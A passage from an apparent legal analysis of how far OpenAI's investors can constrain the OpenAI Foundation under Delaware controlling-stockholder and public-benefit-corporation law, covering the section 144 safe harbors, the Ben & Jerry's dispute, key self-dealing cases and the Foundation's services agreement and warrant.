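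The argument that a minority vote is too costly is weaker at OpenAI than at a listed company with thousands of small stockholders. A listed company has to campaign at length to reach people who may ignore it, whereas OpenAI Group could ask Microsoft, SoftBank and its other large investors fairly quickly. These investors have expert advisers and enough at stake to read the documents. But section 144 lets the company and its controller choose how a deal is approved, so investors cannot use it to insist on a vote unless the deal would buy out substantially all stockholders other than the controller.

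## Three views of how far investors can constrain the Foundation

The section 144 safe harbors apply to transactions, but the decisions that could cost OpenAI's investors the most may not involve a transaction with the Foundation. OpenAI Group might delay a profitable model, give a product away or turn down a large customer because its directors think the mission requires it. Investors who objected would have to rely on both controlling-stockholder law and public benefit corporation law, and courts have said very little about the second.

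Lawyers and scholars who have studied OpenAI's structure disagree about how much Delaware controlling-stockholder law protects investors. Some think that directors' duties to investors limit how far the company can put its mission first, while others think the Foundation can sacrifice profit at little legal risk. A third view is that lawsuits matter less than investors' money, staff loyalty and the overlap between the two boards. Several writers hold parts of more than one view. None of those discussed here speaks for OpenAI's investors, and the argument most favorable to investors comes mainly from campaigners who feared it was correct.

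### Duties to investors as a limit on the mission

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. Ten days later, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that this might change little. Its signatories included Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor and author of a book on public benefit corporations, and Tyler Whitmer, a former commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

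Their argument depends on the difference between choosing directors and deciding what duties they owe. The nonprofit could fill every seat on the company's board, but those directors would owe the same balancing duty as directors chosen by investors. Suppose the company could earn billions from a product that the nonprofit thought harmful. The directors might conclude that the balance favored selling it. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same facts and duty, and might feel bound to make the same choice.

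In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer said that the nonprofit had its own hand on the lever in the old LLC, but in a standard PBC it would only decide whose hand was there. The host suggested that directors who simply followed the nonprofit's wishes would risk a suit from investors, and Whitmer agreed that this was "about right" unless the charter changed the default.

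The podcast's show notes go further, stating that PBC directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits", even if the controlling stockholder wants them to. This is too strong, because directors who must balance several interests can still give one more weight than another. They can't ignore stockholders' financial interests altogether, though, which OpenAI's old operating agreement came close to allowing.

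The campaigners' arguments are also in some tension with each other. Not For Private Gain calls a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", because only significant stockholders can enforce it and no reported case shows anyone doing so. Whitmer added in the interview that Delaware courts defer heavily to directors. But the same deference would protect directors who favored the mission over profit. The campaigners can fairly say that most of the stockholders with enough shares to sue care more about profit, so directors have more reason to fear a suit for neglecting profit than one for neglecting the mission. A cautious board might avoid a decision that would provoke Microsoft even if its lawyers expected to win.

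An investor's lawyer could make a stronger argument from the duty of loyalty. Section 365 of the corporation statute protects a balancing decision only if the directors who made it were informed and disinterested. Most of OpenAI Group's directors also owe duties to the Foundation. If a court decided that this divided loyalty made them interested, they would lose much of their protection. The campaigners did not need this argument because they wanted to free directors from investors' claims.

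OpenAI's October 2025 charter addressed part of the campaigners' complaint. Not For Private Gain had asked for a clause that put the mission above every other interest on every subject, but the charter does so only for safety and security issues. This is close to the minimum that Whitmer described in May, when he said that directors' duty to balance interests must yield at least in critical situations such as the release of an unsafe frontier model. Directors' duty to investors no longer prevents them from putting the mission first in that situation, which was the campaigners' main example. On other questions, such as what to charge for a product or whether to offer it free in poorer countries, directors must still weigh stockholders' interests, and the May 2025 argument still applies.

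Whitmer had also doubted that a charter could eliminate the balancing entirely, since the statute requires some, and had warned that stockholders could challenge any clause meant to do so. OpenAI's lawyers may have had this risk in mind. The charter presents the safety rule as applying after the board has "considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests, so OpenAI could argue that the balancing has already happened. No Delaware court has decided whether balancing once, in advance, is enough.

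Whitmer gave a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, after the recapitalization closed. He regretted that the nonprofit had given up exclusive control over AGI, which he called a "poignant loss" for the public, but thought the attorneys general had won major concessions on safety and oversight.

### The case that the Foundation can put profit second

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written by its outside lawyers, describes the investors' position very differently. It answers a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had asked California's attorney general to step in. It says investors in the old subsidiary had clear notice that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. It also says the company could reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing them anything, and that Microsoft had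 invested on the same terms as everyone else, "with profit always subordinated to the social mission".

The lawyers were describing the capped-profit entity that OpenAI was about to replace, which weakens the argument that it is unfair for investors who accepted those terms to complain when the company acts on them. The lawyers promised that the new corporation would provide "accountability to investors and other stakeholders" and explained that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure. The investments it secured were conditional on changing that structure. SoftBank's lawyers could quote these passages to show that their client had paid for something better than the old terms.

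The argument from notice applies more strongly to anyone who invested after October 2025, because the new charter is public. SoftBank could read the safety clause before it invested another $30 billion in 2026. But it could also read that directors must balance the mission against stockholders' interests on all other matters, so it had notice of its rights as well as their limits. And buying with notice doesn't waive the duty of loyalty.

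The attorneys general's conditions give the Foundation another reason to put the mission first. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the attorneys general expect the Foundation to use its power to appoint and remove directors to further the mission. They could apparently intervene if it appointed, or failed to remove, directors who acted against the mission. If the Foundation favored the mission too heavily over profit, investors could bring a legal claim, but such a claim is untested.

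Under the conditions, anything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do or decide in that role also counts as a safety and security issue. Read literally, this would let the committee bring almost any subject under the mission-only rule by making a decision about it. A court would probably resist that reading if the committee set subscription prices. Still, the definition would make it hard for investors to argue that a decision about releasing a model was a commercial matter.

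Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, make the fullest case that investors have little legal protection, though they see this as a danger of OpenAI's structure. They write about what they call investor-overriding guardians, people who choose their own successors, answer to no investor, and can sacrifice profit for a social mission. The Foundation's directors fit this description.

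Fried and Reiter expect the safety clause to cover a great deal, because many AI projects raise safety questions and the charter protects directors and officers who merely help others comply with the clause. Where the clause doesn't apply, directors must balance profit, the mission, and the interests of other people affected, but neither the statute nor the courts have set a minimum weight for profit. A board could give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. If a stockholder challenged the board's decision, informed and disinterested directors would lose only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

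They accept that a controller can owe duties when it uses its vetoes, but they think a court would judge the Foundation by the same loose balancing standard as OpenAI Group's directors. If those directors may put profit second, the Foundation can hardly wrong the company by doing the same.

This is persuasive for a decision that costs all stockholders money and benefits the Foundation only by advancing its mission. It is less persuasive when the Foundation also gets something for itself, such as cheap computing power or staff time. Fried and Reiter mention that a personal conflict would change a director's position, but they don't examine dual directors' divided loyalties or apply the entire fairness test to deals with the Foundation. Their conclusion that fiduciary duties impose "essentially no constraint" is therefore broader than their argument supports.

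Not For Private Gain reported that investors need two-thirds of the stock to remove directors. Fried and Reiter, citing the same article of the charter, say that removal takes two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not hold. If the Foundation has about 22% of the votes, that is about 52% of the total, which the other investors could reach without Microsoft. Fried and Reiter still think this power does little to constrain the Foundation, because the threshold is high and the Foundation could immediately replace anyone the investors removed.

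Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI company that is also a public benefit corporation. A trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but a supermajority of stockholders (Anthropic has not disclosed the required percentage) can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. They call this power a "kill switch", and OpenAI's investors have no equivalent.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

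Fried and Reiter know of only one other company whose investors could not dismiss its guardians. Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for progressive politics, had a falling share price when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. Unilever became its only stockholder, but to close the deal it agreed to fill only two of the eleven board seats and let the nine independent directors choose their own successors.

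Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and a majority of the board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

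The arrangement broke down over Israel, where Avi Zinger had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's since the late 1980s. Activists began pressing the board around 2014 to stop sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel in some other way, a statement that the chief executive had added against the board's wishes and that the board publicly disowned. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

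The board said its social mission justified the decision. Fried and Reiter disagree, because the acquisition agreement tied the mission to the company's historical concerns, such as sustainability and opposition to bovine growth hormone, and the company's articles called it "nonpartisan".

Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Israeli customers and Zinger sued. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the fall to blame on the guardians. The activist investor Nelson Peltz joined Unilever's board the next year.

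In June 2022, before Zinger's license expired, Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished. The independent directors' attempt to end the sales had led to Zinger owning rights that he had previously licensed.

The board sued Unilever for breaching the acquisition agreements, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever refused to fund Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024 after Unilever rejected Mittal's next choices too.

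Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own cause. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, partly over safety, and soon had to take him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and several safety-minded researchers later left the company. Two companies are very little evidence for a general rule. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one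 of the disputes the paper discusses.

Ben & Jerry's is of limited use to OpenAI's investors as a legal precedent. The company was a Vermont corporation with a single stockholder, and its board's suits were mainly about breach of contract. Unilever prevailed by handing over the disputed business and then separating itself from the rest. OpenAI's investors may be able to sell their own shares, but OpenAI Group can't sell material assets without the Foundation's consent. The case does show that an investor with enough commercial power may defeat a mission-minded board without winning a fiduciary suit.

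### Pressure from money and staff

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a reason to expect the same at OpenAI. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the pressure comes from stockholders, who will sell to a bidder that promises higher profits. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their boards from stockholders, but the chapter argues that the threat to their commitments comes from other people.

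On this account, the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, whereas OpenAI's engineers could leave for a competitor, and Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to operate. Employees also had a lot to lose, as a share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When the board dismissed Altman, some outside investors pulled out of plans to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

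The events of that week fit the theory well. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by Monday 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One director had told executives that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission", according to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite. This may well have been right as a matter of law, since the old operating agreement put the mission first, but the board still gave in within five days of the dismissal. Some investors had considered suing but did not need to.

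The employees' motives are harder to establish. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI rejected the suggestion that they had acted for money, saying nothing supported it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it is speculating about this. But the threat would have been just as effective if every employee had signed out of loyalty to Altman. The Foundation's practical concern is whether staff would make such a threat again, which probably depends on the issue. Engineers who rallied behind a popular chief executive might not rally behind a model that many of them thought unsafe.

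Investors can also constrain the Foundation by attaching conditions to funding, though this works more slowly. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit structure, and OpenAI replaced it in 2025. Investors won that change by bargaining, although the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control.

Investors also lose this kind of leverage once they have paid. SoftBank made its last payment for the 2026 round in October and can no longer threaten to withhold it. The investors with the most influence are those OpenAI still hopes to attract, and in early December OpenAI was well short of its $20 billion target. A mission intervention that frightened them could cost OpenAI funding even if it was lawful.

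The overlap between the boards is a subtler influence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies suggesting that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over. The paper also suggests that OpenAI's 2023 board was too remote from employees to foresee their reaction. Directors who serve on both boards should be better informed, but they will also hear more often about revenue targets and competitors.

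In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue that the law should focus less on a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors and more on its independence from investors with a stake in the business. They think US law has few safeguards for the latter. They discuss OpenAI's structure before the October 2025 recapitalization, but their concern largely remains because the recapitalization left outside investors with about three-quarters of the equity.

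Eldar and Ørberg distinguish businesses that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls so that the business itself serves a social purpose. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is in the first group, and OpenAI was in the second before its recapitalization. In a footnote, they write that the recapitalization appears to have moved OpenAI toward the first group, because the Foundation now holds a large block of ordinary equity and plans to spend money on health and other causes.

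Fried and Reiter read the new structure differently. They point out that the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk and the trust that controls Hershey mostly need their companies to make money, so their interests are close to those of other investors. But the OpenAI Foundation's only legal purpose is its mission, which may require it to give up profit.

Both accounts describe part of the Foundation. Its vetoes and safety committee would make little sense if it only wanted income, yet its stake gives it a strong financial interest in the company's success. If the Foundation owns 22% and an intervention reduces OpenAI Group's value by $100 billion, it loses $22 billion that it could have spent on charity. Even under the income model, the Foundation could still conflict with investors. Eldar and Ørberg note that a nonprofit owner may want dividends now to pay for its projects, while other stockholders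 may prefer the company to reinvest.

Fried and Reiter come close to this third position when they predict the Foundation's behavior. They doubt that its directors will seriously harm investors in the near future, although they think the law would allow it. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors because it expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Holding back a model also does less good if competitors release something similar, and the engineers who built it might take their work elsewhere. Fried and Reiter are less confident about the longer run, because nobody in 2000 expected the directors of Ben & Jerry's to fight Unilever.

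Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, is skeptical for another reason. Delaware courts have not defined the balance that PBC directors must strike, and Latsonas expects these companies to keep favoring stockholders while benefiting from the form's good reputation. If so, investors may rarely have grounds to sue.

### Where the views part

The most important disagreement is about what counts as self-dealing. If a court treated a mission intervention as an ordinary balancing decision, investors would probably lose, as Fried and Reiter argue. But an investor could argue that the Foundation had used the company to advance its own charitable purpose at the other stockholders' expense, and that they did not share in the benefit. If the court agreed, the Foundation might have to prove that it had treated them fairly.

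The Foundation could then try to use the section 144 safe harbors. It may struggle to form a committee of disinterested directors, because the board is made up largely of its own directors. The alternative is a vote of the minority investors, which would add to Microsoft and SoftBank's commercial leverage.

It is also unclear how freely the Foundation may use its votes and vetoes. The Foundation would say that it may refuse a sale of the company or replace a director if the mission requires it. Investors would answer that a controller has a duty not to use those powers to harm the company or minority stockholders. Fried and Reiter expect such duties to have little effect, but their reasoning depends on courts applying the loose PBC balancing standard to a stockholder as well as to directors.

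The safety clause raises a similar problem. It protects directors and officers who comply with it, but it doesn't mention the Foundation's own liability as a controlling stockholder. The clause could displace the Foundation's duties too, or it could leave investors with a claim against the Foundation when they have none against the board.

Finally, investors would have to decide whether a suit was worth bringing. In a derivative suit, any damages would go to OpenAI Group, so the Foundation would get back part of what it paid through its own shares. An order blocking a decision might be worth far more to investors than damages, but they would have to persuade a judge to grant it before the decision took effect.

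## Which Foundation actions count as self-dealing

An investor who wants the Foundation to prove that it acted fairly must first show that the Foundation stood to gain something the other stockholders did not. Without such a gain, a Delaware court would normally apply the business judgment rule, and the investor would normally lose. A controller has no general duty to put other stockholders' wishes ahead of its own. Pollman and Will (2025) write in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* that controlling stockholders "owe fiduciary duties only in limited circumstances". Lori Will, the Vice Chancellor who sent *Rutledge* to the Delaware Supreme Court, may well decide some future cases.

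The 2025 amendments to the Delaware Code made it more important whether a Foundation action counts as self-dealing. A controller does not owe damages for carelessness alone, so an investor seeking damages from the Foundation has to show disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit.

### The wording of section 144

Section 144 defines a controlling stockholder transaction to include direct dealings between the company and its controller, as well as any act from which the controller "receives a financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally". A lease between OpenAI Group and the Foundation would meet the definition even at a market rent. A merger with an outside buyer would also meet it if the Foundation were paid an extra fee.

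The word "other" means the benefit need not be money, but the controller must receive it. The same section describes a director's "material interest" more broadly, as an actual or potential benefit, including the avoidance of a detriment. The Foundation's lawyers could argue that legislators knew how to include potential benefits and chose not to for controllers.

If a decision meets the definition, the controller can use the safe harbors, but case law still determines whether the controller breached a duty. A broad reading of "other benefit" could therefore help the Foundation by letting it seek protection for decisions that cost investors money. The Foundation would probably argue first that it had received no benefit, and rely on the safe harbor if that argument failed.

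### Sinclair, Synthes and Maffei

The leading case on self-dealing is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien*, decided in 1971. Sinclair owned 97% of Sinven, which operated in Venezuela, and filled Sinven's board with its own directors, officers and employees. Between 1960 and 1966 Sinven paid $108 million in dividends, $38 million more than it earned, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien*. Francis Levien, a minority stockholder, claimed that Sinclair had drained Sinven to meet its own need for cash.

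The court applied the business judgment rule to the dividends because every stockholder received a proportionate share. Levien also complained that Sinclair had expanded in other countries through its other subsidiaries. That claim failed because the opportunities did not belong to Sinven.

Levien won his claim over a contract in which Sinclair had caused Sinven to sell its oil to another Sinclair subsidiary, which paid late and bought less than the agreed minimum. Sinclair's group received the oil, the minority had no share in it, and Sinclair could not show that failing to enforce the contract was fair. The court defined self-dealing as a parent's use of its control to get something from the subsidiary "to the exclusion of, and detriment to, the minority stockholders". An investor therefore has to show harm to the minority as well as an exclusive benefit to the parent.

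Law professor Robert Thompson, quoted in Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court's 1971 Opinion in Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (2008), reads the case as allowing majority owners to act selfishly if the minority benefits in proportion. He adds that this part of *Sinclair* did not become a model for other situations, and that later doctrines restrict controllers more.

*In re Synthes* (2012) applied the idea of equal treatment to the sale of a whole company. Hansjörg Wyss, the controlling stockholder of the medical device maker Synthes, supported a takeover by Johnson & Johnson for cash and shares. A group of private equity firms had been interested in a cash deal, but only if Wyss left part of his investment in the business. Other stockholders sued, claiming that he had favored Johnson & Johnson because he wanted to cash out. Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the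 suit because Wyss had received the same price in the same form as everyone else. Strine thought a controller's wish for cash could create a conflict only in rare cases, such as a rushed sale at a poor price to meet an urgent need. Wyss also had no duty to accept a worse deal for himself so that the others could get a better one.

A recapitalization that treats all shares alike can still be a conflicted transaction if the controller gets a unique benefit (Practising Law Institute, 2019). In *IRA Trust v. Crane* (2017), NRG Yield gave all its stockholders new shares with very little voting power. It could then raise money by issuing more of these shares without diluting the voting control of its parent, NRG. The Court of Chancery treated keeping that control as a benefit only NRG received, although NRG got no extra money.

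The most recent major ruling is *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), which concerned the travel website company Tripadvisor. In 2023, its board and its parent's board voted to convert both companies from Delaware to Nevada corporations. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* reports that stockholders would have rejected the move without the votes of the controller, Gregory Maffei. The Court of Chancery applied entire fairness because Nevada law might make it harder to sue Maffei and the directors, a benefit that other stockholders would not share.

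The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It limited entire fairness review to transactions that give the controller a material benefit that other stockholders don't share, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court and Applies Business Judgment Review* (2025). The court found protection against lawsuits that nobody had brought or threatened too hypothetical to qualify. Paul, Weiss notes that the result might differ if a company moved to escape a pending or threatened suit.

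A later Chancery decision may limit *Maffei*. According to the law firm Morris James, it concerned a transaction that left an LLC as the surviving company, with fiduciary duties waived. The judge allowed the claim to proceed and considered whether the waiver covered past conduct, how far any dispute had developed, and how much of the duty of loyalty the waiver removed. If the Foundation backed a plan to turn OpenAI Group back into an LLC that waived fiduciary duties, this decision would help investors more than *Maffei*. The materiality requirement comes from case law, as section 144's definition of a controlling stockholder transaction does not mention materiality.

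### The Support and Services Agreement

The clearest case of self-dealing is the Support and Services Agreement between OpenAI Group and the Foundation. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General sets out its main terms:

- OpenAI Group must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and operational support.
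- The Foundation pays nothing for these.
- If the two disagree about what is reasonably needed, the Foundation's board decides.
- OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

An agreement by OpenAI to provide services to the Foundation is a contract between a company and its controller, so it meets section 144's definition whatever "other benefit" means. It would very likely be self-dealing under *Sinclair* too, since the Foundation alone receives the services and the other stockholders bear most of the cost. For example, if the Foundation asked for $2 billion worth of computing for disease research, it would bear $440 million through a 22% stake, and the other stockholders would bear the remaining $1.56 billion.

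The Foundation could still prove that the agreement was fair. The agreement covers only reasonable requests, and any access to advanced research or intellectual property must preserve their value. It was also part of a larger exchange in which investors received ordinary shares and the Foundation gave up its right to profits above the old caps. California's attorney general relied on several promises, including the promise of free services, in deciding not to object to the recapitalization. Without that promise, investors might not have received their shares. These arguments are stronger for the agreement as a whole than for an unusually large request made under it.

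So far the Foundation's programs have been small compared with the company's $852 billion valuation. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But its giving is growing quickly. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants (TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*). It has also committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on the risks and benefits of AI (ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*). Giving programs of that size free models and computing could cost investors a meaningful amount.

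### Changes to the warrant

The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, which depends on a tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years. OpenAI says the number of shares grows as the price rises further above that target. The tax filing lists rights to shares worth about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, presumably the warrant, as well as $140.2 billion of equity. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so investors cannot calculate how much it might dilute them.

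If OpenAI Group only issued the shares that the warrant's existing formula required, it would make no new decision that minority investors could challenge. But lowering the target, extending the deadline or adding shares would be a new bargain with its controller, which they could challenge. If such a change made the warrant $10 billion more valuable, holders of 78% of the stock would lose $7.8 billion.

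The warrant could also influence the Foundation's decisions on matters that don't directly involve it. Options become more valuable when a company takes bigger risks, and dividends usually lower the share price, so the Foundation might prefer risky projects and low dividends. In 2026 a court would probably find the resulting benefit to the Foundation too speculative under *Maffei*. It could decide otherwise in 2040 if the share price were just below the warrant's target and OpenAI Group's board approved a huge share buyback that raised the price above the target.

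OpenAI Group might also give the Foundation more ordinary shares to answer complaints that the charity received too little in 2025. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed a fair exchange and that a court or regulator could require a further transfer. OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's board. A voluntary gift of shares would be self-dealing, though the Foundation might defend it as settling a real claim. If a court ordered the transfer, investors would have to challenge the order itself.

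### Selling the equity and keeping control

Aguilar and Bracy also point out that the Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and still control the board through its separate Class N stock. The California agreement doesn't appear to prevent this, and its notice requirement doesn't cover sales of the Foundation's other shares.

A sale to an outside buyer would probably not be self-dealing. Stockholders may generally sell their shares when they like, and the Foundation has an obvious reason to sell, since almost all its wealth is in OpenAI stock and it has promised billions in grants. *Synthes* suggests that wanting cash is not enough to create a conflict.

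The answer changes if OpenAI Group helps with the sale. If the company bought the shares itself, the Foundation would be getting cash from the company. The company could also let the Foundation sell in a public offering while other holders had to wait, which would give the Foundation an opportunity denied to the others. The dividends in *Sinclair* were acceptable because all stockholders were paid in proportion to their shares, whereas a buyback open only to the Foundation would pay the other stockholders nothing.

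A complete sale of its equity would also weaken the Foundation's defense in later disputes. The Foundation can currently argue that it would share any loss it caused. After the sale, it would bear no immediate loss from a decision that reduced OpenAI Group's value, although the warrant would still give it a reason to want a high share price in 2040.

### Grants that help or hurt the company

When the Foundation makes a grant from its own funds, OpenAI Group is not a party and gives up nothing. The grant may still affect the company. The $25 billion commitment includes open health datasets, which competitors could also use to train their models, and a grant might support researchers who publish damaging findings about ChatGPT. Investors would dislike these effects, but a controller's duties concern how it uses its control over the company, and the Foundation doesn't need that control to give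 away its own money.

Grants that help OpenAI Group, perhaps by paying hospitals to adopt AI, give minority investors even less reason to complain because the extra revenue benefits every stockholder. An attorney general would have a more natural objection, that the charity was subsidizing a business.

A grant comes closer to self-dealing when OpenAI Group contributes to it. The company might give free computing to the Foundation's grantees, or a director who serves on both boards might use the company's confidential plans to choose a project that competes with the company. In *Weinberger*, the court faulted Signal partly because two directors who served on both boards had used UOP's information for Signal's benefit.

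### Whether progress on the mission is an "other benefit"

Suppose OpenAI Group gives schools in poor countries a free version of ChatGPT because the Foundation's directors think the mission requires it. The company loses revenue and the Foundation receives no money, shares or services. An investor could call this self-dealing only by arguing that progress on the mission is itself a benefit to the Foundation.

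The argument that progress on the mission counts as a benefit to the Foundation has some force. A charity has no owners to enrich, and money is useful to it only because it pays for the mission. If progress on the mission never counted, the law would treat $1 billion of cash as a benefit to the Foundation but ignore the good works that the cash would have bought. Section 144 expressly includes non-financial benefits, and *IRA Trust v. Crane* shows that an intangible advantage can be enough. Many investors may also care much less than the Foundation does about schools in poor countries, so they would not share the benefit in any way that matters to them.

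*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) gives investors some further support. To protect craigslist's public-service culture from eBay, which owned 28.4% of the classified-advertising site, the two men who controlled it adopted a plan that discouraged eBay from buying more stock or selling its stake as a block. The Court of Chancery struck the plan down, reasoning that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly rejected increasing the corporation's value for stockholders. But the court applied enhanced scrutiny and did not treat the culture as a benefit the two men had received. Craigslist was also an ordinary corporation, and Delaware did not have public benefit corporations until 2013.

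The Foundation's best answer to a claim of self-dealing is that OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the same mission, so free access for schools would advance the company's own stated purpose. If a court treated this as a private gain for the Foundation, almost any decision that favored the mission over profit would be suspect because the Foundation shares that mission. Directors would face legal risk for doing part of what the PBC statute requires of them.

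The Foundation's equity also means that it loses money when OpenAI Group does. This makes reckless interventions less likely, but it doesn't align the Foundation with investors as closely as it may seem to. The Foundation can get $1 billion of charitable work much more cheaply if OpenAI Group pays, as this comparison shows (leaving out taxes and the warrant):

| Who pays for $1 billion of charitable work | Cost to the Foundation | Cost to other stockholders |
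|---|---|---|
| The Foundation, from its own funds | $1 billion | nothing |
| OpenAI Group, if the Foundation owns 26% | $260 million | $740 million |
| OpenAI Group, if the Foundation owns 22% | $220 million | $780 million |
| OpenAI Group, if the Foundation has sold its shares | nothing | $1 billion |

A court could sensibly identify self-dealing by asking whether OpenAI Group had paid for something the Foundation would otherwise have paid for itself. If the Foundation had promised to fund tutoring in a thousand schools and then had OpenAI Group provide it free, the Foundation would have saved an identifiable sum. That saving is a financial benefit, so the court would not have to decide whether good works count as a benefit too. If OpenAI Group offered the same tutoring as part of its own plan, without relieving the Foundation of any commitment, the case would look like an ordinary balancing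 decision.

No Delaware court has adopted this test, but it fits the requirements in *Sinclair* that the parent get something from the subsidiary and in *Maffei* that the benefit be material. Under the test, a Foundation decision that only advanced its mission would probably not count as self-dealing. Investors would have a stronger claim if the decision also saved the Foundation money or strengthened its control.

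An older case on corporate philanthropy also suggests that courts are reluctant to intervene. Occidental Petroleum agreed to pay for a Los Angeles museum that would display the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer, and carry his name. Stockholders sued, and in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a modest settlement, partly because outside directors had approved the gift and the claims would have been hard to win. Hammer's personal benefit was much easier to see than the Foundation's would be with the schools.

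### Terms fixed before later investors bought

Many investors acquired shares after the recapitalization had fixed the services agreement and the warrant. Amazon committed to invest in February 2026 (Amazon, *Equity Commitment*, 2026), and SoftBank bought another $30 billion of stock that year. These investors would struggle to challenge the 2025 terms. A complaint that a company gave too much to its controller is normally derivative, and section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute limits derivative suits to those who owned stock at the time of the transaction. Later investors could also factor the known terms into the price they paid, though PitchBook's point about the warrant shows that they didn't know everything.

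Among the earlier investors, Microsoft agreed to the restructuring, and SoftBank had made funding conditional on a change of structure. A court would be reluctant to let either company keep its new shares while challenging the terms that came with them. An employee who was never asked to consent would have a better argument, though probably less money for a lawsuit.

None of this lets the Foundation do whatever it wants later. Sinclair already owned more than 96% of Sinven when Levien bought his stock, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Levien v. Sinclair Oil Corporation*, but Levien still won on the oil contract. The Delaware Supreme Court objected mainly that Sinclair had chosen to bind itself by the contract and then did not make its own affiliate comply.

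The warrant leaves the Foundation little discretion as long as nobody changes its formula. The services agreement requires a new judgment each time the Foundation asks for staff or computing, and investors who owned stock at that time could challenge the request even if they bought long after 2025. The Foundation could answer that it was only using an existing right, which should be enough for a modest, well-documented request because courts usually let a stockholder rely on its contracts. This defense would be weak if the Foundation asked for far more than its programs needed, or if OpenAI Group's directors handed over valuable research without the protections the agreement requires. As in *Sinclair*, the controller would then be taking more than the contract allowed, and the directors who should have refused would be its own appointees.

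## Whether OpenAI could use the safe harbors

If the Foundation asked OpenAI Group for $2 billion worth of free computing, section 144 would spare it from proving that the request was fair if either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the minority investors approved it. The committee would be hard to form because every director of OpenAI Group also serves the Foundation. A vote is practical, but Microsoft and SoftBank together would come close to deciding it.

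### Who sits on the two boards

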